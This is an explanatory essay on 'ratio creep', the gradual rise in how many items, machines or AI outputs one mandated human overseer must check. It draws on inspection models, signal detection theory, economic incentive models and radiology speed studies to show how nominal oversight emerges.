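# Ratio Creep: How Mandated Human Overseers Come to Supervise Too Much

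## What a human oversight mandate fixes and what it leaves open

A human oversight mandate is a law, licence condition or payment rule that allows work to go ahead only if a person, the *overseer*, inspects, verifies, supervises or approves it. Such rules govern meat plants, medical laboratories, pharmacies, operating theatres and control towers, and more recently software that makes decisions about people. Many of them specify who the overseer must be far more exactly than how much work one overseer may take on.

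Suppose a country requires a licensed inspector to examine every refilled gas cylinder before it leaves the plant and to sign a certificate for it. When the law takes effect, one plant fills 400 cylinders a day and employs one inspector. Ten years later, the plant has new filling equipment and ships 1,200 a day, but it still has one inspector. Her licence is current, and she signs a certificate for every cylinder. The plant has obeyed the law throughout, without needing a rule change or an exemption, yet she now has a third as much time for each cylinder as she had at the start.

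### What a rule can fix

The cylinder law requires a licensed person inside the plant and a signature, but it sets no limit on volume. It is a *headcount mandate*, a rule that requires a human to be present or to approve without limiting how much that human covers. A *workload cap* limits how many items, patients or cases one overseer may cover in a given time.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets the strictest kind of cap for small civilian drones in the United States, barring anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. The preceding provision also limits, in effect, where people can do this work, because it requires direct visual observation of the aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations work, notes that an operator can seek a waiver from the cap.

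The European Commission's *Article 14*, a July 2026 consolidated text from the European Union's AI Act, covers "high-risk" AI systems, on which the Act places its heavier duties. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The article does not limit how many outputs one person may cover in an hour, and the two-person rule adds a second reviewer without limiting how many matches each one checks. The rules are not yet binding; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

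Article 14 arguably limits volume indirectly, because oversight has to be commensurate with the risks and a person with three seconds per output can hardly interpret it correctly. That seems a fair reading, but a regulator would have to argue for it, whereas it could check compliance with a numerical cap by counting. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises governance frameworks generally on the same grounds: they list what overseers must be able to do, with little on whether people realistically can do it at each decision. In its audit checklist, *Human review*, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough time, but it names no figure. A fixed figure would become outdated when the work got easier or harder.

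### Three forms of oversight

How much one person can oversee depends on the type of oversight. In *item-by-item checking*, the overseer checks each unit in turn, as with the cylinders. In *concurrent supervision*, one person is responsible for several processes running at once, such as drones in the air. In *on-call assistance*, the human acts only when a system sends a request for help and does not watch it between requests.

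Each of these has a *supervision ratio*, the number of items, patients, operations or vehicles per overseer. The figure is useless without its time base, because "1,200 cylinders per inspector per day" is a rate, while "ten drones per pilot at any one moment" is the number supervised at once.

An inspector given twice as many cylinders has half the time for each, but a pilot who goes from five drones to ten may lose very little, because most of the time a drone needs no attention. The effect depends on how often a drone needs help and how long the help takes. Robotics researchers combine these two quantities in a measure called fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one operator can run. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of an interface for supervising drone fleets, used pilot trials and the event rates in its simulation to estimate that each drone would need its operator about once every 263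 seconds, and that an intervention would take 24.81 seconds on average, including the time to grasp the situation. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives about 10.6 drones, and the study then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

The figure of 10.6 is closer to a maximum than to a comfortable load. With ten drones, the operator would be busy about 94% of the time, and two drones can easily need help in the same half minute. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which uses a slightly different version of the formula, cites earlier findings that one operator can command eight to twelve robots, and adds that the number rises when a single order can go to many robots at once. *GURU* describes field studies for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, but that person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

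An on-call operator's workload depends on how often the machines request help. If 50 warehouse robots each call once every two hours and each call takes 90 seconds, the operator handles 25 calls an hour, which is 37.5 minutes of work. With 100 robots, each hour would bring 75 minutes of work, and the queue would grow all day. If better software then halved the number of calls, one person could cover all 100 robots with the original workload. The tolerable ratio also depends on what happens to a machine while it waits. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who help automated vehicles past road works, bases the limit on how long a vehicle can go without attention and how many missed requests are acceptable. However few machines an on-call operator covers, she will not learn of a danger that the machine fails to recognise.

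A ratio of 100 may mean overload, boredom or a normal day, depending on the form of oversight, and a ratio for one form can't be converted into a ratio for another. This matters most when an organisation changes its form of oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that human approval of each action by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, is already under strain. It cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. A company that follows this advice moves from item-by-item checking towards on-call assistance. Its number of actions per reviewer will rise sharply, but no one can tell from that rise alone whether the actions that matter get more scrutiny or less.

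### Attention per item

For item-by-item checking the arithmetic is short. *Attention per item* is the time an overseer has for each item:

attention per item = working time ÷ number of items

If several overseers share the work, the time available for checking is the sum of their working times. Suppose the cylinder inspector can spend seven hours of an eight-hour shift checking, which is 25,200 seconds. She has 63 seconds per cylinder at 400 cylinders a day, and 21 seconds at 1,200.

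This average usually overstates the time she has for each cylinder. Any paperwork or walking during the seven hours reduces it, and if half of the day's cylinders arrive in a two-hour rush, she has 12 seconds for each of those. People also spread their attention unevenly. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated hiring, describes a manager whose software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them, so an average time per candidate would understate the attention given to greens and overstate the attention given to reds.

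*Presorting* complicates the calculation further. Cheaper staff or a machine check the items first and remove some of the faulty ones before the overseer sees them. If 60 of the 1,200 cylinders have faults and a camera removes 50 of them, the inspector handles 1,150 cylinders, 10 of them faulty. She has 22 seconds for each cylinder instead of 21, but she meets one fault in 115 cylinders instead of one in 20. The camera now does part of her job, and whether she needs less time depends on which faults it can detect.

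### Ratio creep

*Ratio creep* is a rise in the supervision ratio over time while the law still requires an overseer. Unlike abolishing the role, it leaves the plant with an inspector's signature to point to. If parliament repeals the cylinder law, everyone can see that the inspector has gone, and the plant can no longer point to her signature.

Ratio creep also differs from lowering the qualification. A legislature might let a trained technician sign in place of a licensed inspector, and the plant might then hire three technicians for the price of two inspectors. Attention per item would go up while expertise went down. The two changes can also happen together, as illustrated by Part 108, a proposed American rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*,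 an operator would have to name an operations supervisor and, as needed, flight coordinators, but neither would need a remote pilot certificate. AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026) reports that operations which now manage a handful of simultaneous flights under a waiver could grow to 100 or 200 aircraft. Those figures are per operation, not per person, so they are not yet a supervision ratio. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) described the rule as still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

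Ratio creep seldom produces an event that anyone would report. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when AI agents produce more than people can review, and warns that this can set in long before any particular failure slips through. Similarly, nothing in the plant's records marks the day when the inspector no longer had enough time to inspect the cylinders.

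But whether a higher ratio makes the checking worse depends on how long a proper examination takes. Suppose it takes 30 seconds by hand. At 63 seconds per cylinder the inspector had about twice the time she needed, and at 21 she has too little. If a gauge lets her do the whole examination in 8 seconds, the ratio has still tripled, but she has more than two and a half times the time she needs. That is a better margin than in the first year. Employers push the ratio up mostly because of cost, but their reasons don't settle whether the checking has suffered.

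### Three tests of nominal oversight

*Nominal oversight* meets the legal requirement but no longer changes outcomes, because the overseer lacks the time or power to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. It treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. Nominal oversight is hard to detect because outsiders can rarely observe a person's attention or intentions, so the tests below rely on things that leave a trace.

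The time test compares how long the legally required act takes with the time available for it. Without the gauge, 1,200 examinations of 30 seconds need ten hours, but the inspector has seven, or 21 seconds per examination. Some of her certificates therefore record examinations that cannot have happened as described. The test needs only a production log and a stopwatch, but it can mislead in both directions. An overseer with ample time may not use it, and one with very little may still exercise real oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a person who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, which they count as a real decision. The law also often leaves the required act vague, and 21 seconds is enough if "examine" can mean a glance.

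The power test is whether the overseer can stop the system or reject its output, and whether this ever happens. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, draft guidance on automated decision-making updated in March 2026, says a human reviewer should have the authority to alter a decision and should use it before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's objections. A log of rejections, which the ICO's checklist also includes, helps expose these.

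The log is hard to interpret. If the inspector rejects 6 of 1,200 cylinders, there may have been 6 faulty ones, all of which she caught, or 60, of which she missed 54. In the second case her *miss rate*, the share of real defects or dangers that an overseer fails to catch, is 90%, but the log is identical. Presorting can also lower the number of rejections, because the camera has already removed most of the faulty cylinders. A high number of rejections doesn't prove good checking either, since a nervous inspector may reject many good cylinders. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, describes the distinction in detection theory between the ability to tell flawed work from sound and mere readiness to reject.

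The effect test is whether more errors would get through without the overseer, and it comes closest to the purpose of the law. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of human oversight, measuring effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. One way to run the test is to insert known faults. If the plant slips 20 bad cylinders into the stream and the inspector finds 2, the log looks clean because the inspector is missing faults. For AI decisions, the ICO's checklist similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

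Even this test can go wrong. If a dangerous fault turns up only three times a year, an inspector who catches half of them still has a one in eight chance of catching none in a given year, and she will look useless. The filling crew may take care because they know that someone checks, so a week without her would show no difference but a year might show a large one. She can also pass the test after she has stopped reading the test dates, because she still spots crushed valves at a glance and keeps those errors from getting through. And the test as worded counts only the errors she stops, although Gaube and colleagues point out that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own.

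There is little good evidence of how much effect human oversight has. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Where a mandate is in force, the most direct comparison, running the line for a while with no overseer, would break the law. The remaining methods are planting faults to see whether the overseer catches them and taking a second, slower look at a sample of what the overseer passed.

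## Why mandates that count people invite more work per person

The owner of the cylinder plant can't dispense with the inspector, but he can spread her pay over more cylinders.

### The cost per item

If an overseer costs *w* dollars an hour and checks *q* items an hour, each check costs *w/q*. At $90 an hour and 30 items an hour, that is $3 an item. The employer can't remove the role, and *w* is hard to lower because the required licence keeps the pool of candidates small. The remaining way to save money is to raise *q*. At 60 items an hour, each check costs $1.50.

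Going faster has its own cost if the overseer then misses more. Let *d* be the share of items that are defective, *m(q)* the miss rate at speed *q*, and *H* the harm from one missed defect. The firm bears only a share *s* of that harm, and customers, patients or bystanders bear the rest. Its cost per item is then:

*w/q* + *s* × *d* × *m(q)* × *H*

The total cost to everyone is the same expression with *s* equal to 1. Suppose that 1% of items are defective, a missed defect costs $10,000, the firm bears 20% of the harm, and doubling the speed from 30 to 60 raises the miss rate from 5% to 10%.

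| Cost per item | 30 an hour | 60 an hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's time | $3.00 | $1.50 | −$1.50 |
| Expected harm | $5.00 | $10.00 | +$5.00 |
| Total for everyone | $8.00 | $11.50 | +$3.50 |
| Firm's share of the harm | $1.00 | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
| Total for the firm | $4.00 | $3.50 | −$0.50 |

The firm raises *q* because it gains 50 cents an item, while other people lose $4. It would keep the slower speed only if it bore more than 30% of the harm. Its share could be 20% without any dishonesty, for example if investigators trace one in four missed defects back to the check and the firm pays 80% of the damage in those cases.

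If the miss rate rises in a straight line through those two points, the cheapest speed for a firm that bears all the harm is about 23 items an hour. That speed rises to 52 if the firm bears 20% of the harm, and to 104 if it bears 5%. Real miss rates may not follow a straight line, but as long as they rise with speed, a firm has a reason to go faster when it bears less of the harm.

By the same reasoning, a firm allowed to drop the overseer would do so only if it bore less than about 0.6% of the harm. So in this example the mandate adds a person only at firms with almost no stake in what that person catches, and those firms also gain the most from speed.

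*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that deploy AI agents. Each company weighs the cost of verification against the liability it actually faces, and as that liability approaches zero, it cuts its verification budget to the feasible minimum. Under a headcount mandate, that minimum is one licensed person. The temptation to cut is strong when a product's appeal is that it runs without people, because effective oversight can undermine the value of an agent's autonomy, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out.

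A profit-seeking firm does not necessarily check too little. In the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), more verification by all firms expands useful production and raises wages, which lowers the return each owner expected. Without a risk common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. That result depends on wages across a whole economy, so it is a weak guide to one meat plant or pharmacy. But it does show that the profit motive alone would not establish that the firm in the table checks too little; that conclusion depends on the $4 of harm to outsiders.

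### Five routes to a higher ratio

Employers and agencies can raise *q* in several ways while keeping the overseer:

- Presorting leaves the overseer a cleaner stream, in which each item seems to need less of her time.
- Combining posts gives one person the duties that two people used to hold.
- Recounting the unit changes what counts as one item, so that the official ratio stays level while the work behind it grows.
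- A waiver lets some sites exceed the usual limit, and the regulator later makes the higher limit the general rule.
- Moving from watching to on-call assistance lets one person cover more machines, and it avoids the fading vigilance that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats as the weakness of monitoring.

### Policy drift

A public agency has no profit to raise, but its budget limits how many hours of inspection it can pay for. Suppose the budget pays for 100,000 hours a year, and the industry's output grows from 3 million items to 6 million. Inspectors go from checking 30 items an hour to 60, even though no one ordered the change. Keeping the old pace would cost another $9 million a year at $90 an hour. The agency also has reason to prefer faster inspection to a backlog, because a backlog brings complaints within days, while a missed defect may never be discovered.

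In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) calls this kind of change *drift*, which he defines as a change in a policy's operation or effect without significant change in its structure. Hacker agreed with the prevailing scholarly view that most American social programmes had survived decades of attack, but argued that they covered a shrinking part of the risks people faced.

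One of his examples is a 1974 employee benefits law that exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation. Few people noticed the exemption at the time. Employers then rushed to set up such plans, and after that they only had to stop Congress from revising the exemption.

Hacker expects drift when it is hard both to repurpose an existing policy from within and to pass a new law. If legislation is blocked but the people who run the policy have wide discretion, he expects *conversion*, in which they use the policy for new purposes. If the policy is entrenched but legislation is possible, he expects reformers to add new policies on top of it. They rewrite the policy openly only when neither obstacle is large.

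Many oversight mandates seem to fit the conditions for drift. The law specifies who must do the checking, a profession defends the post, and few politicians want to abolish a safety check. As the volume of work grows, each item can then get less checking while the law stays the same. Changing what counts as one unit is closer to conversion, because officials use their discretion to give an old word a new meaning.

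Hacker acknowledges that some drift is inadvertent, and he warns against assuming that a policy should naturally adjust to every change in circumstances. Intent is easier to show when someone has proposed an update, such as a workload cap, and an organised group has blocked it.

### Migration towards the safety boundary

Drift explains how a rule can stay the same while the work changes. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why the work moves in a dangerous direction. His 1997 paper, *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a workplace as a space with three boundaries. The firm fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push away from economic failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. People constantly vary how they do a job and so discover cheaper and easier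 ways to do it. Together, the two pressures move the work towards the safety boundary.

An overseer whose manager doubles her quota can keep her workload bearable by giving each item less attention. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did this when reviewing AI agents' work, skimming it and relying on passing tests to judge whether code was correct. The study treats these habits as necessary adaptations to agents too fast and complex to follow in full. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise describes skimming as a trade-off that even a conscientious reviewer may make when the consequences of missing an error feel remote.

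Rasmussen also explains that nobody notices because hazardous workplaces usually have several layers of defence, so a breach of one has no immediate visible effect. If a leak test follows the cylinder inspection, the inspector can miss more defects for years without an accident. The people who run the leak test may also be testing less carefully because they trust the inspector. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate departments made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, and none of them could easily see how its choices reduced the others' margin of safety.

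Rasmussen draws heavily on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, and those cases can't show how many organisations faced the same pressure and stopped in time. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a computer simulation, which supports the logic of the account but doesn't show how often the drift happens in real workplaces.

### Measured volume and unmeasured misses

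A manager can read the number of items checked from a daily log, but usually has no such figure for the number of defects missed. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer rewards only the part of a job that it can measure. In the model of Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a worker chooses how much effort *t* to put into each task, at a personal cost *C(t)*. With a fixed sum on top of pay rates *α* for the measured results *μ(t)*, the worker chooses the effort that maximises:

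*α* · *μ(t)* − *C(t)*

Suppose an overseer can spend each minute either reviewing more items or examining the current one more carefully, and both are equally tiring. If *μ* includes only volume, a bonus for volume means she always earns more by working faster. A larger bonus draws even more of her attention away from careful review.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be on other tasks that compete for the same attention. They also favour putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure ones in another, which suggests that the person responsible for output should not also be the inspector.

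Flat pay doesn't remove the incentive to rush if an overseer loses her job for falling behind a quota, since the quota rewards speed just as a bonus does. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentives when performance is hard to assess. A workload cap is such a constraint, because an overseer gains nothing by working faster once she reaches it.

An employer may want good checking but be unable to see whether it is happening. The employer in the cost table may know the miss rate exactly and still choose 60 items an hour, because other people bear most of the harm. Planting known faults would give the first employer the missing information, but it would do little about the second unless a regulator, court or customer also saw the results.

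### The overseer as bearer of blame

A signature identifies someone to blame when a check fails. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for a failure that the operator had limited control over. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

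Elish's examples include the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the steam generator tank. Managers had also tolerated clogging filters for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error in their headlines. Elish finds a similar mismatch in aviation, where American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software controls for much of the flight.

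High ratios make it easier to find someone to blame. Rasmussen observes that workers almost never follow rules exactly, so after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke one. An overseer whose quota leaves too little time for the full procedure breaks the rules on item after item. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, whose speed and volume exceed what the legally responsible human can control.

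If blaming the overseer also reduces what the firm pays, it lowers *s* and makes speed more profitable. With the table's figures, if the firm's share falls from 40% to 20%, doubling the speed gains the firm 50 cents per item instead of losing it 50 cents. The mandate itself would then encourage the higher ratio.

That last step goes beyond Elish's evidence, which concerns whom the public blames, not who is legally liable. Many legal systems hold employers liable for their employees' negligence, even when the public blames the employee. Operators don't always get the blame, either. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its software and manufacturer.

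### What pushes the other way

Liability affects *s* directly, but only when someone can trace a defect to the check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also lists insurance requirements, disclosure rules and damage to reputation among the pressures that make firms spend more on verification.

Insurance can discourage or encourage heavier workloads. If the premium rises when an overseer covers more items, the firm pays for the added risk immediately. If the premium is the same at 30 items an hour as at 60, the insurer pays for the extra misses and the firm keeps the saving. Insurers that compete hard for customers may not ask many questions. In Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents, competition in the depressed market of the 1980s neutralised the underwriters, and shipowners influenced the societies that classified their vessels.

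Unions can resist heavier workloads, and Rasmussen places them among the bodies that turn legislation into rules for particular workplaces. But their interests only partly match the public's, since a union might accept a higher ratio in return for better pay or a promise of no layoffs.

A professional board can discipline a licence holder who signs for work she didn't do, which gives her a reason to refuse an impossible quota. Her refusal is most effective when the employer can't easily find another licence holder. But if the board has no power over the manager who set the quota, the threat of discipline puts more pressure only on her.

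Safety campaigns can also counter the pressure to cut costs, but Rasmussen thinks they work only for as long as they continue. Financial penalties work less well on public agencies, because an agency pays damages with public money and no owner loses by it. Legislators, auditors, staff unions and the press have to push back against cost-cutting instead, and they may do so only after a scandal.

### When one person can safely cover more

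Ratios also rise because equipment improves. Elish accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. The American military once needed at least one operator for each uncrewed aircraft. *GURU* describes a DARPA programme in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

In the cost model, better equipment lowers the miss rate at each speed. Suppose a new scanner halves it. The firm that bears 20% of the harm had chosen 52 items an hour and now does best at about 73. Its miss rate still falls, from 8.7% to 6.1%. At the old speed it would have fallen to 4.3%, so the firm has used about two-fifths of the possible improvement to go faster. As with the cylinder inspector's gauge, someone who saw only that the ratio had risen 40% could not tell that the checking had improved.

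Rasmussen cites cases in which people used up far more of the gain, such as research finding that drivers with anti-lock brakes adapted their behaviour in ways that offset the safety benefit. But he also argues that working close to a known boundary can be safer than insisting on a wide margin, which may erode unpredictably under pressure. A firm that has measured the ratio at which misses start to climb, and stays below it, could be safe even if its ratio looks alarming.

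Performance on ordinary days can be misleading. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research showing that more automation improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but leaves operators less aware of the situation and worse at recovering when the automation fails.

Several kinds of evidence would help to separate safe expansion from cost-cutting. If the ratio rose before the new equipment arrived, or rose just as much at sites that never got it, the equipment can't be the explanation. An employer who matches the workload to the difficulty of the work should also lower the ratio when items become harder or a scanner breaks. Among firms that use the same equipment, if those that bear a smaller share of the harm run faster, cost probably explains at least part of the difference.

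The most direct evidence is the catch rate on planted faults at the old ratio and the new one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends periodically measuring this rate with reviewers working unaided, and comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong. If a machine errs in 4% of cases and its reviewer overrides 0.5%, at least 3.5% of all cases go through with an error. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside such figures.

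A test of the new ratio should include planted faults both with the scanner on and with it off. If overseers at the new ratio catch as many faults as before with the scanner on but far fewer with it off, the safe ratio depends on how often the scanner fails and how quickly someone notices the failure.

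## How speed affects what a human checker catches

The cost comparison between 30 and 60 items an hour assumed that doubling the pace doubles the miss rate, from 5% to 10%. Inspection researchers have a formula for how pace affects the miss rate, and it often predicts a larger increase.

### The search model

A checker looks over an item until she finds a fault or gives up. Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger, in *Two-component model of security inspection*, use a model of this search that goes back to Drury's work on sheet metal in the 1970s. The chance that she has found a defect after *t* seconds of searching is roughly:

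1 − exp(−*t*/*T*)

*T* is the average time she would need to find that defect if nobody hurried her, and exp(−*t*/*T*) is her miss rate.

The formula assumes that a checker looks at random spots on the item, without remembering where she has already looked. Suppose she makes four glances a second and each has a 22% chance of revealing the defect. She will miss it about 37% of the time if she looks for one second and about 14% of the time if she looks for two, so each extra second helps less than the one before it.

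The table shows the formula's results for one checker over an hour, if *T* is 1 second and 1% of items are defective. The numbers don't describe any real workplace.

| Time per item | Items per hour | Chance of finding a defect | Defects caught | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1,800 | 86% | 15.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 second | 3,600 | 63% | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| Half a second | 7,200 | 39% | 28.3 | 43.7 |

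Cutting the time per item from 2 seconds to 1 doubles the number of items checked and multiplies the miss rate by 2.7, so about 5.4 times as many defects get through. Part of that increase comes from the extra volume. If the plant had hired a second checker and kept the old pace, 4.9 defects an hour would have got through instead of 13.2.

The checker also catches more defects per hour at the faster pace. A manager who counts only the items she rejects would conclude that the inspection had improved.

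Speeding up multiplies misses by the largest factor when the checker has plenty of time. At 4 seconds per item she would miss about one defect every six hours, and halving her time per item would multiply the number missed by almost 15. In the earlier cost example, the miss rate would rise from 5% at 30 items an hour to 22% at 60. The firm that bore 20% of the harm would then lose money by doubling the speed, and only a firm that bore less than about 9% would still gain.

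Ghylin and colleagues tested the model on 416 airport screeners, who each judged 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. They fitted the curve to the times at which each screener correctly reported a bomb. The curve accounted for about 82% of the variation on average, which is a good fit for data on individual people. But the screeners chose their own pace, so the test supports the shape of the curve without showing what would happen if a manager halved their time.

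### What the formula leaves out

The factor of 5.4 depends on several simplifications. Each item has at most one defect, all defects are equally hard to find, and the checker spends all her time searching. She also recognises every defect she looks at and never rejects a sound item.

Real checkers also need time for things besides searching, such as deciding and pressing a key. If those take half a second per item, the checker misses 22% of defects with 2 seconds per item and 61% with 1 second. With only half a second, she has no time to search.

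A checker who scans in an orderly pattern, without looking anywhere twice, does better than one who searches at random if she has enough time. With the same average search time of 1 second, she misses half if she is given 1 second and nothing if she is given 2, because by then she has covered the whole item. *Extension of the visual search models of inspection* derives the curves for orderly search, with and without overlapping looks. But according to Ghylin and colleagues, inspection data usually fit the random model well.

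Extra time also doesn't help a checker catch defects she wouldn't recognise. Suppose she would fail to recognise 20% of defects even while looking straight at them. She then misses 31% at 2 seconds per item and 49% at 1 second, so doubling the volume multiplies missed defects by 3.2. She needs training or a better instrument to catch the 20% she doesn't recognise.

Researchers disagree about how random misses are. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, report that people looking for a letter T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets. Earlier work they cite found that missing a T once tended not to change the chance of missing it again in the same display, as the formula assumes.

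*Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. When a display mixed an easy target with a hard one, people missed a target both times in 17.8% of cases, compared with 4.8% when both targets were easy. Chance alone could explain the repeated misses on the easy displays but not on the mixed ones, because people kept missing the same hard targets. A second look by the same checker may therefore catch fewer hard defects than the formula implies.

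### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Once the checker sees a mark, she has to decide whether it is a crack or a harmless scratch. *Signal detection theory* separates two things that affect this decision. *Sensitivity* is her ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, and the *decision threshold* is how strong the evidence has to be before she rejects an item.

In the standard version, each item gives her some amount of evidence that it is faulty. For sound items the evidence varies around an average of 0, and for faulty items around a higher average, *d′*, measured in standard deviations. She rejects an item when the evidence exceeds her threshold, *c*. If both kinds of item follow a normal distribution, with Φ as its cumulative probability, then:

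miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)

A false alarm is the rejection of a sound item. Suppose the inspector from the gas cylinder plant checks 1,200 cylinders, 12 of which are faulty.

| Inspector | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Threshold (*c*) | Faulty cylinders missed | Sound cylinders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 2 of 12 | 188 |
| Stricter about evidence | 2 | 2 | 6 of 12 | 27 |
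| Less able to see the difference | 1 | 1 | 6 of 12 | 188 |

Pressure can produce the second row without any change in her skill. If every rejection stops the line and brings a supervisor over to ask why, she'll start letting doubtful cylinders through, even if nobody tells her to lower her standards. People at the plant welcome the drop in false alarms, but she also misses three times as many faulty cylinders.

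The results in the third row could come from having too little time to gather evidence. The miss rate is the same as in the second row, so the plant has to compare false alarms to tell the two cases apart. If she has become stricter about what she rejects, management could help by making rejections less trouble for her. If she can no longer tell good items from bad ones, she needs more time, more training or a better gauge.

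### Radiologists at double speed

Few experiments have made professionals work faster than they normally would. *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya and colleagues, 2015) describes one with five radiologists at a teaching hospital. After the researchers measured each radiologist's usual reporting time, each radiologist reported 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at normal speed and another 12, of similar complexity, at twice that speed.

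The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse when reading faster. Since they would also read twice as many scans an hour, the number of major misses per hour would rise about 5.3 times. This is close to the 5.4 in the illustration only by coincidence, because the study counted misses per case and the formula counts them per defect.

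The difference is only ten cases among five people. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study in several hospitals, with scans closer to an average workload, and for evidence on what happens when radiologists keep up the faster pace for long periods.

Other experiments have found little or no loss of accuracy. Whitaker and Cox, in *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, gave 30 X-ray images to 21 final-year radiography students, split into three groups of seven. Students with 15 seconds per image got 83% right, those with 30 seconds got 78%, and those with unlimited time got 75%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and groups of seven are too small to show that time pressure is harmless. The fastest group made roughly half as many false alarms as either of the others, perhaps because students with more time convinced themselves they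 saw fractures.

Whitaker and Cox also describe an experiment by Edwards and colleagues, in which 14 radiologists read three batches of 30 images at different speeds. False alarms fell under time pressure. Nearly all the radiologists coped with half their original time, but they said they couldn't keep it up. A short test can therefore make a workload look sustainable when it isn't.

Hospital records are mixed too. *Computed tomographic colonography* measured how long radiologists spent on 4,862 CT scans of the bowel. Those who took longer over scans they called normal found slightly more polyps. Each 16% increase in time went with a 1% increase in detection, a far smaller effect than in the double-speed experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital, which found that speed seemed to matter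 less than other human and technical factors. But Yee's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* (2022) reports on a study that found radiologists made more errors reading brain and nerve scans on high-volume shifts.

These studies compare different things. A radiologist who reads quickly by choice may be quick because she is very good, and her record doesn't show what would happen if her employer doubled her quota. To understand ratio creep, we need to compare the same person at two speeds, as Sokolovskaya and colleagues did in their experiment. Comparing busy and quiet shifts comes closer to this than comparing fast and slow readers, but busy shifts may also bring more urgent or difficult cases. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports a similar warning from the radiologists Muroff and Berlin about generalising from a few readers and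 a few images.

There is good evidence that skill can make people both faster and more accurate. Ghylin and colleagues tested 82 airport screeners who had completed an average of 88 twenty-minute sessions on a training program, and 334 who were untrained. The trained screeners took an average of 5.7 seconds to report a bomb correctly, compared with 9.1 seconds for the untrained screeners. They were also much better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones, though the researchers disguised the exact detection scores for security reasons.

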